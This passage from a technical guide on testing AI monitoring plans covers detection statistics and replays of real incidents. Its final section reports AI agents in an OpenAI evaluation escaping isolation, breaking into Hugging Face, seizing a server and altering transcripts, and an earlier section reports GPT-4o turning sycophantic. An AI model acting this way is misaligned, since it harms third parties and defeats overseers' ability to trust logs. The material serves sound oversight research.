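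The definition is also all or nothing. A monitor that responds to only 2% of failures can still satisfy δ = 1 when it does respond. A row that passes this check has met a minimum requirement, but the team still has to measure the monitor's detection rate.

Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, and people discovered these through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. All five evaluation failures were silent, which was almost inevitable because the paper defines this class as failures of the measurement itself. Without them, the silent share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%.

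The labels are one person's judgement. A second rater checked 20 incidents and agreed on the class of failure every time, but did not check whether the incidents were silent. Some of the systems were not AI, such as Horizon, the accounting software behind the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of British sub-postmasters.

The choice of incidents matters more, because Bajaj took them from court documents, regulators' files, company reports, academic papers and the press, which mostly cover failures that did serious harm. Failures that a monitor caught early rarely reach a court, so the true share of silent failures could be much lower than 53%. It could also be higher, since undiscovered failures are missing too. The study gives a reviewer good reason to look for listed failures that would leave no signal, but the 53% doesn't estimate any plan's miss rate.

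### Coverage of failure types and of traffic

In a monitoring plan, "90% coverage" could mean 90% of failure types or 90% of traffic, and a plan can cover one well and the other badly.

Four of the six failures in the table have a monitor, so coverage of failure types is 67%, but only one row has no gap. The coverage figure also depends on how the team draws up the list. Splitting one well-monitored server fault into ten rows would raise it without any change to the monitoring. It is therefore better to count the severe failures separately. Of the four catastrophic or critical failures, two have a monitor and all four have gaps.

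Listing failures that don't apply also affects the measured detection rate. *Independent verification system for intracavitary brachytherapy* used a published list of failure modes to test software that checks plans for a form of radiotherapy. The software could detect 34 of 44, or 77%. Five of the other ten did not apply, and excluding them would raise the rate to 87%.

For traffic, the English-only safety classifier covers 70% of the chat assistant's conversations. But suppose that 60 of every 100 requests for malicious code are in other languages, perhaps because users have noticed that those requests succeed more often. The classifier can then catch at most 40 of the 100, however accurate it is. For any type of failure,

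detection rate ≤ share of those failures that occur in monitored traffic

if the monitors are the only source of alerts. The overall share of traffic is a good substitute for the right-hand side only if failures are spread evenly, and misuse often won't be.

Traffic can go unmonitored for ordinary reasons. An operator may monitor its website but not the version that other companies build into their products, or it may exempt customers who paid for privacy. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the research group METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. A reviewer can ask for a list of every route into the system and the monitors on each. During a trial, the operator can also compare the number of conversations in its billing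 records with the number each monitor processed.

### Using detection scores to choose what to test

A long list will contain more failure modes than a team can test. FMEA ranks them by giving each one three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effects would be, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how hard it would be to notice. A detection score of 10 means the failure would almost certainly go unnoticed. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

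Shebl and colleagues object that this multiplication has no mathematical basis. The scores are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Very different failures can also receive the same number. A catastrophic failure that is rare and invisible might score 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, while a mild one that happens constantly and is fairly easy to notice might score 4 × 10 × 5 = 200. A reviewer of a monitoring plan learns more from looking at the severity and detection scores separately.

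A more basic objection is that the scores are guesses. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that raters' scores for 17 of 34 failure modes in lung radiotherapy varied by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. In *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine*, raters agreed fairly well on detection for the riskiest processes (a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) but poorly on occurrence (0.14). Raters who agree can still be wrong, since they may share a mistaken belief about a monitor.

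Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, compared such a guess with data. Their radiotherapy clinic checks each treatment plan twice. Staff found eight dose calculation errors at the first check and two more at the second. If there were N errors in total and each check catches a share p of the errors that reach it, then

Np = 8 and (N − 8)p = 2

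which gives p = 75% and N of about 11. The chance that an error passes both checks is 0.25², or about 6%, whereas a national expert group's scores implied about 2%. With only ten errors found, Kim and colleagues did not consider the two figures inconsistent. The method also assumes that both checks are equally good and independent. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, the true miss rate is higher.

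Other guesses have been further off. Kornek and colleagues assume in their scoring system that a check by a second person misses 10% of failures, but Kim and colleagues cite a study in which physicists' reviews missed 62% of the errors that reached them.

These results are a good reason not to accept a detection score as evidence that a plan works, but the scores can still help a team decide what to test. Shebl and colleagues accept that scores may guide a team, as long as lowering them does not become the goal. *AAPM Medical Physics Practice Guideline 8.a* used scores from 25 medical physicists to identify the most effective of the many recommended tests for radiotherapy machines.

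Even a complete row in the table of monitors and thresholds needs testing. Boston and colleagues placed a single known error in each of 100 sets of accounting documents, then ran an AI auditing system on the documents with and without the errors. The monitors' alerts were indistinguishable between the two runs. The system treated every document as an invoice, and this larger fault hid the effects of the errors. Boston and colleagues deliberately chose a system with known defects, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, but the table alone would not have shown the problem.

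The most valuable tests are often of severe failures with a good detection score, such as a 2. The team is relying on those monitors, and if the guess is wrong, nobody has a reason to look for the failure in any other way. If a failure gets a 10, the worst score, because it has no monitor, a test would only confirm the gap, and the team should spend the time building a monitor instead.

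## Calculating whether the data would show the failure in time

Even if a failure in the table has a signal, a log, a monitor and an owner, the monitor may examine too few cases to raise an alert before serious harm occurs. A reviewer can check this before anyone builds the monitor, with arithmetic based on how often the failure occurs, how many cases the monitor examines, how many false alarms the operator will tolerate, and how soon the operator has to know. If the plan calls for detection within a month but it would take six months of data to show the failure, the team has to change the plan.

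### Rare failures

Suppose the chat assistant's plan has reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a day, and a certain failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one report applies, with the failure rate p in place of the reporting rate. The chance that one day's reading includes at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, reviewers must read about 3/p conversations, which is 30,000 here and takes 30 days. By then the failure will have occurred about 3,000 times.

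By the same rule, if reviewers read 30,000 conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, which still allows up to 100 failures a day.

Thirty days is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read and that a single case is enough to convince the team. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the failures, the wait is 43 days. If they recognise every failure but the team needs three cases to be convinced, the wait is 90 days.

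Sampling riskier conversations at a higher rate can greatly shorten the time needed to detect a failure. Suppose a quick classifier gives every conversation a risk score, and reviewers read 500 conversations a day from the riskiest 1% and 500 from the rest. The time saved depends on what share of the failures the classifier puts in that 1%.

| Sample of 1,000 conversations a day | Chance of seeing a failure each day | Days for a 95% chance |
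|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% | 30 |
| Weighted, riskiest 1% contains half of the failures | 92% | 2 |
| Weighted, riskiest 1% contains 1% of the failures | 9.5% | 30 |
| Weighted, riskiest 1% contains none of the failures | 4.9% | 60 |

The last row shows the delay when the classifier rates this kind of failure as safe. The delay only doubles because half of the reading still comes from ordinary conversations. A plan that used its whole reading budget on the 1% of conversations rated riskiest would never find the failure.

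Estimating a rate from a weighted sample requires a correction. Each conversation from the riskiest 1% counts as 20, and each one from the rest counts as 1,980. A single failure among the ordinary conversations would therefore add 1,980 to that day's estimate, although the true number of failures is 100. The estimate is right on average but varies widely when the classifier overlooks many failures.

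*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) measured the gain on six datasets that were already labeled. It combined weighting with stratification (dividing the cases into groups and sampling from each). On a private dataset where the model erred in 0.44% of cases, labeling 500 cases chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as labeling about 3,000 chosen at random. On an image dataset where the model erred in 19% of cases, the gain was less than twofold. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighting alone did no better than random sampling because the risk scores were poor. Even the 0.44% error rate is 44 times the failure rate in the chat example, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for failures as rare as those in the chat example.

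### Falling accuracy

Other failures are a decline in something that was never perfect. Suppose the diagnostic model finds 90% of diseased patients at launch (a sensitivity of 0.90) and a change at the hospital lowers this to 0.85. One more missed cancer proves nothing, because the model always missed some. The number of diseased patients a test needs is approximately

n = [z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

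where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the drop, z_β is 0.842. Then

n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 252

If 1% of patients have the disease, 200 scans a day include two diseased patients, and the hospital needs 126 days to collect 252 of them. If biopsy results take another 60 days, the hospital can run the test after 186 days. By then the model will have read 37,200 scans and missed about 19 cancers that it would previously have found. Even then, the test has a one in five chance of failing to detect the drop.

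Larger drops are much easier to detect. The last column covers a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients. None of the figures include the wait for labels.

| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to | Diseased patients needed | Days, all patients | Days, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1,471 | 736 | 7,355 (20 years) |
| 0.85 | 252 | 126 | 1,260 (3.5 years) |
| 0.80 | 69 | 35 | 345 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

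Monitoring overall sensitivity would take even longer to reveal a failure in the subgroup than testing the subgroup directly. If sensitivity falls to 0.80 in the subgroup and stays at 0.90 for everyone else, overall sensitivity falls only to 0.89. Detecting that drop would take nearly eight years, compared with 345 days for a test on the subgroup alone.

Pooling data from several hospitals helps, though some groups remain tiny. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 217,672 mammograms, of which 7,346 were suspicious or worse. One scanner model produced only 19 of those 7,346. If a hospital's new scanner were of that model, even this dataset would provide little evidence about how many cancers the AI misses on it.

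The figure of 252 also assumes that the old sensitivity is known exactly. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish a test against a fixed minimum from a test against the model's measured performance before launch. The second kind must also account for error in the earlier measurement. With equal numbers of diseased patients before and after launch, the hospital would need about 540 in each period, so the wait after launch would grow from 126 days to 270.

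A trial of Google's mammography model shows the same difficulty in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports running the model at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The 9,266 screens included 73 cancers found at screening. By the formula above, 73 cancers would give only about a 43% chance of noticing a drop from 0.90 to 0.85.

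The team did find another problem after about two weeks. The model recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Every screen counts towards a recall rate, whether or not the woman has cancer, so data for label-free measures like this one build up far faster. However, these measures can't show how many cancers the model misses.

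### Repeated checks

A hospital is unlikely to wait 126 days and test once. If it tests every week at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

and the average is 2.6 false alarms a year. Separate weekly tests for ten subgroups would add another 26. A stricter level would reduce these numbers, but a week's data contain only 14 diseased patients, so a strict weekly test would rarely notice a five-point drop.

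A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. After each batch of patients, staff update a score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of missed cancers in batch t and k is an allowance for the misses staff expect anyway. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

For the diagnostic model, a batch could be 40 diseased patients, collected over 20 days. The model misses four of them on average when its sensitivity is 0.90 and six when it is 0.85, so k = 5 is halfway between. If five successive batches contain 4, 6, 7, 5 and 8 missed cancers, the score goes 0, 1, 3, 3, 6. With h = 6, the alarm comes after the fifth batch, although no single batch looks alarming.

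Engineers compare such rules by their average run length, which is the average number of batches before an alarm. The run length should be long while the model works and short once the model fails. The next table converts run lengths into time for a drop from 0.90 to 0.85, with and without the wait for labels.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
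| Each batch on its own, alarm at 8 misses | 1.3 years | 82 days |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 1.6 years | 80 days |
| Each batch on its own, alarm at 9 misses | 3.5 years | 148 days |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 4.9 years | 118 days |

The CUSUM does better in both pairs, but only slightly when the hospital tolerates frequent false alarms. Raising h from 4 to 6 triples the time between false alarms but adds 38 days of delay, during which the failing model misses about four more cancers.

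A CUSUM also depends on a good guess about the size of the failure. With an allowance of k = 5, the chart would take about a year on average to raise an alarm after a drop to 0.88, because that drop produces only 4.8 misses per batch. Gomon and Nelissen (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that badly chosen parameters cause false alarms as well as long delays, and they propose a more general chart for patient survival data.

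Published tests on simulated data show a similar trade-off. *KAISEN* (2026) introduced a shift halfway through each of 48 simulated runs of clinical risk models and tried several thresholds, measured in standard deviations (σ). At 4σ, the chart detected the shift in 41 runs and raised a false alarm once every 10 time windows on average. At 8σ, false alarms fell to one every 52 windows, and the chart still detected the shift in 38 runs. At every threshold tested, it missed at least seven of the 48 shifts.

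CUSUMs can react quickly when data are plentiful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a clinic with 100 chest radiographs a day and changed the kind of images on day 31. A CUSUM detected the change one day after it began, while the daily averages moved towards the alarm limit without clearly signalling a problem. All 100 radiographs a day could reveal this change because it was in the images themselves, but in the hospital example only two patients a day provide evidence about sensitivity.

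### Sequential tests

A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff look at the data. In a simple version, staff keep a running ratio that starts at 1. For each diseased patient, they multiply it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 if the model missed the disease, or by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94 if the model found it. They raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. As long as sensitivity remains 0.90, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%.

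If sensitivity is 0.85 from the first day, the alarm comes after about 250 diseased patients on average, or 125 days. If the failure starts after a year without failure, the average delay rises to about 450 days, because the ratio typically shrinks to about 1/2,800 during that year and has to climb back. A CUSUM makes nearly the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, but its score can't fall below zero. It therefore reacts faster to a late failure, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

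The sequential tests in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) don't require a guess about the size of the drop. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the model's average error rate since launch and an upper bound on its error rate before launch. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerated amount. But the average since launch changes slowly. If the error rate holds steady for a year and then rises by five points, the average will have risen by only 2.5 points after another year. A plan could reduce this delay by restarting the test at intervals, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

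### Making a few labels go further

Zhang and colleagues' own method also uses a second model to label the cases that people haven't checked. It then uses a small set of true labels to correct that model's mistakes on average. In experiments that included monitoring a language model, the method raised alarms earlier than using the true labels alone.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many labels such a correction saves. If ρ is the correlation between the second model's labels and the true ones, and unlabelled cases are plentiful, then

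labels needed with predictions ≈ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without them

Suppose the chat assistant gives wrong answers to 20% of health questions, and a second model recognises 80% of the wrong answers while wrongly rejecting 10% of the right ones. Then ρ², the squared correlation between the second model's verdicts and the doctors' grades, is about 0.43, so doctors need to grade about 43% fewer answers.

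The saving is very small when failures are rare. In the earlier example, failures occurred in one of every 10,000 conversations. The chat assistant's monitors detected 80% of them, but more than 90% of the alerts were false. If those alerts served as the second model's labels, ρ² would be about 0.06, so the operator would save about 6% of the labels. For a failure this rare, the alerts are more useful for choosing which conversations people read.

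### Late and missing labels

All these calculations assume that labels arrive and are representative. Any delay in receiving them adds to the time to detection, whichever test is used. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. For the diagnostic model, a second radiologist's reading could stand in for the biopsy. Dolin and colleagues caution that such substitutes add noise and can become less reliable over time.

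Missing labels are more dangerous because they can make a failing model appear to work well. Suppose every patient the diagnostic model flags has a biopsy, but only a tenth of the cancers it misses are ever diagnosed. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the model finds 900 of 1,000 cancers and the hospital learns of 10 others, so the apparent sensitivity is 900/910, or 98.9%. If the true sensitivity falls to 85%, the apparent sensitivity falls only to 850/865, or 98.3%. Detecting that change would take about 1,960 known cancers, or more than three years.

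Kelly and colleagues show how much the labels matter. In older scans from 115,973 women, the Google model's sensitivity was 0.913 when the researchers counted only cancers found at that screening. When they also counted cancers that appeared during the next 39 months, it was 0.541. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original scans, so the model didn't necessarily miss nearly half of the cancers it could have detected. A monitoring plan that compares one kind of figure before launch with the other kind afterwards would produce a false alarm or hide a real failure.

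One remedy is to check some of the scans the model calls clear. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends that radiologists report a random selection of them, because there is no human report to compare with the model's when it works alone. Random sampling avoids the bias but finds missed cancers slowly. If the diagnostic model flags 20 of its 200 daily scans and has a sensitivity of 0.90, about one in 900 of the scans it calls clear contains a missed cancer. Radiologists who read 20 of these scans a day would find one every 45 days on average, even if they never overlooked a cancer.

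### When clinicians act on the output

Clinicians can change the outcome that a model predicted. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, using a hypothetical model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients it flags would return without extra care, and that follow-up appointments prevent half of those returns. The hospital sees only 30 returns, so the model seems to be right 30% of the time when the correct figure is 60%.

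Suppose the model deteriorates until only 40 of the 100 patients would return, and clinicians stop trusting it and no longer arrange appointments. Without appointments to prevent any returns, the hospital sees all 40. The model's apparent accuracy has risen from 30% to 40%, while its true accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40%.

In simulations by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, a chart that ignored this effect was the fastest to detect a drop in the model's accuracy for all patients, but it could be one of the slowest when the drop affected only some of them. The researchers also tried charts that correct for clinicians' decisions by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their risk. The hospital can't start this kind of monitoring until it has studied how clinicians respond to the model, because it needs the study to estimate the weights. The most powerful of the corrected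 charts looked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup and didn't need such a study. It still assumed that the hospital had recorded everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which nobody can verify from the data.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the cleanest solution is to withhold the model's output for a random group of patients, but they add that hospitals would have to examine the ethics. The group would also have to be large. If the hospital withheld the diagnostic model's output for 5% of patients and used only their results, the sensitivity test would take nearly seven years instead of 126 days.

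## Replaying AI incidents that monitoring missed

Someone has to imagine a failure before they can calculate whether a monitor would detect it. Replaying past incidents tests a plan against failures that surprised the people running a real system. In a replay, a reviewer runs the proposed plan on the incident's records in the order they arrived.

### How to replay an incident

The reviewer starts by establishing five dates:

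1. The failure began.
2. The first trace of it appeared in any record, whether or not anyone looked.
3. A monitor raised an alarm.
4. The responsible people recognised the problem.
5. They acted to limit the harm.

Each gap between these dates corresponds to a step in the detection chain. A long gap between the first two dates means the logs were missing something, and one between the second and third means no monitor was checking them properly. The lengths of the last two gaps depend on people. Time to detection runs from the first date to the fourth.

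The reviewer then feeds the records into the plan one day at a time. On each day, the monitors may use only what staff could have known by then, a rule that is easy to break by accident. Suppose a hospital replays the arrival of a new scanner that lowered the diagnostic model's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85. Its database files each biopsy result under the date of the scan, although the result arrived 60 days later. If the replay is sorted by scan date, the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 6 would raise its alarm after 118 days on average, but the hospital would really have waited 178 days. If the plan requires detection within 150 days, it would pass this replay when it should fail.

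Outsiders can rarely get the logs of another organisation's incident, but they can work through a published timeline and ask, for each event, whether their own logs would have recorded it, which monitor would have read it, and whether the reading would have crossed the threshold. This is weaker evidence because the person answering already knows the outcome, but it will reveal if a plan has no monitor for the failure. The four incidents below all have dated accounts from the organisations involved.

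### Anthropic's server faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers intermittently lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why they took weeks to find. The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers began to deploy a fix on 4 September.

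Anthropic said in a notice on 9 September that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true because each person sends many messages. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of being affected. A monitoring plan that sets alarm thresholds only as a share of requests may therefore not trigger an alarm for a fault that affects a third of users.

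Anthropic's standard evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Two more faults appeared in late August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the different symptoms produced a confusing mix of reports. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

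Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September, although it added another model to the list of affected models that same day. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters before each release and promised more sensitive evaluations, to run continuously on the live service.

The public figures are detailed enough to test a simple monitoring plan for the hypothetical chat assistant. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations a day and normally grade 5% of them, or about 50, as poor. The plan raises an alarm if they find 71 or more, which would happen by chance about once every 14 months. If a fault then affects 0.8% of conversations and reviewers grade half of those as poor, they would find about 54 poor conversations a day. The chance of an alarm would be about 1% a day, or roughly one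 in four over the 24 days before the fault got worse. If a whole day were like the worst hour, reviewers would find about 122 and the alarm would come at once. The plan would probably not have detected the fault before Anthropic's users did.

Sorting the same grades by server would work much better. If the affected conversations all ran on one group of servers that handled nothing else, about eight of the 1,000 would come from that group, and reviewers would grade about four of them as poor. An alarm set at three poor conversations out of eight would have an 86% chance of going off on the first day and would give a false alarm about once every six months. This would require no extra reading, but the operator would have to record which server produced each answer.

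### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

Before launch, the company ran offline tests, which measure a model's answers to prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their feedback and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version.

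The A/B test partly measured how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update had also added those clicks as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks the new reward probably made the model more agreeable. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval, so the test was likely to show the failure as an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and none of the tests required for launch measured it. With good numbers on one side and the testers' doubts on the other, OpenAI chose to launch the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

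The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. Detection took only three days, but the chat assistant would have held three million conversations in that time. The three days are counted from the rollout, even though users in the A/B test had already received the faulty model and testers had left the first trace of the problem before launch.

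If the chat assistant's only measure of answer quality were the share of answers with a thumbs-down, with an alarm set for a rise, a replay of this incident would probably not trigger the alarm. The share might even fall. An easy change is to investigate unexpected rises in approval as well as falls. A more direct check is to run each new version on the same 500 prompts, in which a user says something false or proposes something unwise, and count how often it agrees with the user. If the old version agreed on 10% of the prompts and the new one on 20%, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would have a better than 99% chance of detecting the difference.

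Someone could have thought of those prompts beforehand, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. A failure list based on those rules would have included sycophancy, and the empty cell under "Monitor" would have shown that no monitor covered it.

OpenAI afterwards decided that behaviour problems could block a model's launch even when A/B tests and other metrics look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. A reviewer can check whether a plan has a similar rule for when people's judgement conflicts with the metrics.

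### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In late 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo gave its own chronology to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

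Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The new software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and needing to move out of its way. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case, from 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such cases found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, 38 days after the first known case, and the last car received it on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

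Other people's records suggest a longer history. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that Austin's school district reviewed its footage after an incident in Atlanta and found 20 illegal passes since the first week of classes in August. Education Week (2026) reports nine for Atlanta's schools since May 2025. If any of those nine came before the August release, that release cannot be the whole explanation. A reviewer who accepted 20 August as the start date for a replay would leave out the cases most likely to reveal a second cause.

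The regulator, NHTSA, knew much less when it opened its investigation on 17 October. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency acted because of a news report about the Atlanta incident, and its file contained no other incidents and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA judged that earlier cases were highly likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

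The incidents continued after Waymo reported a fix. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have had the update, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

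That explanation does not cover a case from 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other cars passed the same bus. The August fault played no visible part, so a monitor that checked only for that fault would have missed this case. A monitor that counted every pass of an extended stop arm would have caught both kinds of failure.

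In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If NHTSA had found 30 incidents in the two months before the fix and 40 in the year after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen from 15 to about three.

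The Austin figures suggest a fall in passes. The district recorded 14 in about 11 weeks before 5 November and five in the next two weeks. It recorded only four more in the roughly nine weeks to 23 January, although schools were closed for part of that time. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA keeps its total count confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a national rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but citations depend on someone filming the car and reporting it.

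Waymo's monitoring might have passed a replay that tested only whether an alarm went off, since it did pick up the first known case. It looks weaker on speed and on the check after the fix. The bus cameras helped because they recorded passes whether or not the car's software had detected a problem. For the diagnostic model, a regional cancer registry could serve the same purpose, because it records cancers the model missed as well as those it found.

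### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The models were not in public use, but the case is useful because the record of warnings is unusually detailed. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the problem, so the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

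| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff see an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Leaders of incident response are still unaware of the board in early July. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about a network scan. | Responders trace it to the evaluation and the message board. On-call staff let the evaluation continue. |
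| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after an internal server fails. | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, and rebuild it. Evaluations resume on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. |
| 19 July | The security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity. | Staff investigate and stop the evaluation. |
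| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. | OpenAI realises that its own agents may be responsible. |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had already received three warnings, two of them from automatic monitors. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face recognised the attack first. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

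Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI's monitoring would still have scored well if judged only by its count of alerts. A reviewer who replays this incident should record when OpenAI recognized the warning signs and when it acted on them, as well as when the first alert occurred.

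OpenAI has also tested newer monitoring against this incident. It now monitors its agents' written reasoning much more widely and reports that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran records from the incident through an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

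Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no false alarm rate for either, and a monitor that flagged every agent would have done as well. OpenAI also reports that the filters it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' answers in this evaluation as unsafe. This is even weaker evidence, because models in the evaluation are told to attack software, and the filters might well flag an agent that followed the rules. The new system's warning would also have come later than the alert of 27 June, which staff had judged not serious enough to stop the test.

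The records have gaps. METR lacked records of a small part of the agents' activity and had to reconstruct some timestamps. It also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. A reviewer who replays an incident with capable agents should still ask which logs the agents could write to, and check those logs against another source.

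### What the timelines have in common

The next table compares the four incidents. For Anthropic, it covers only the first fault. The Hugging Face column starts on 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others.

| | Claude server fault | GPT-4o update | Waymo and school buses | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began | 5 August 2025 | 24 April 2025, or earlier in the A/B test | Mid-September 2025, perhaps earlier | 12 May 2026 |
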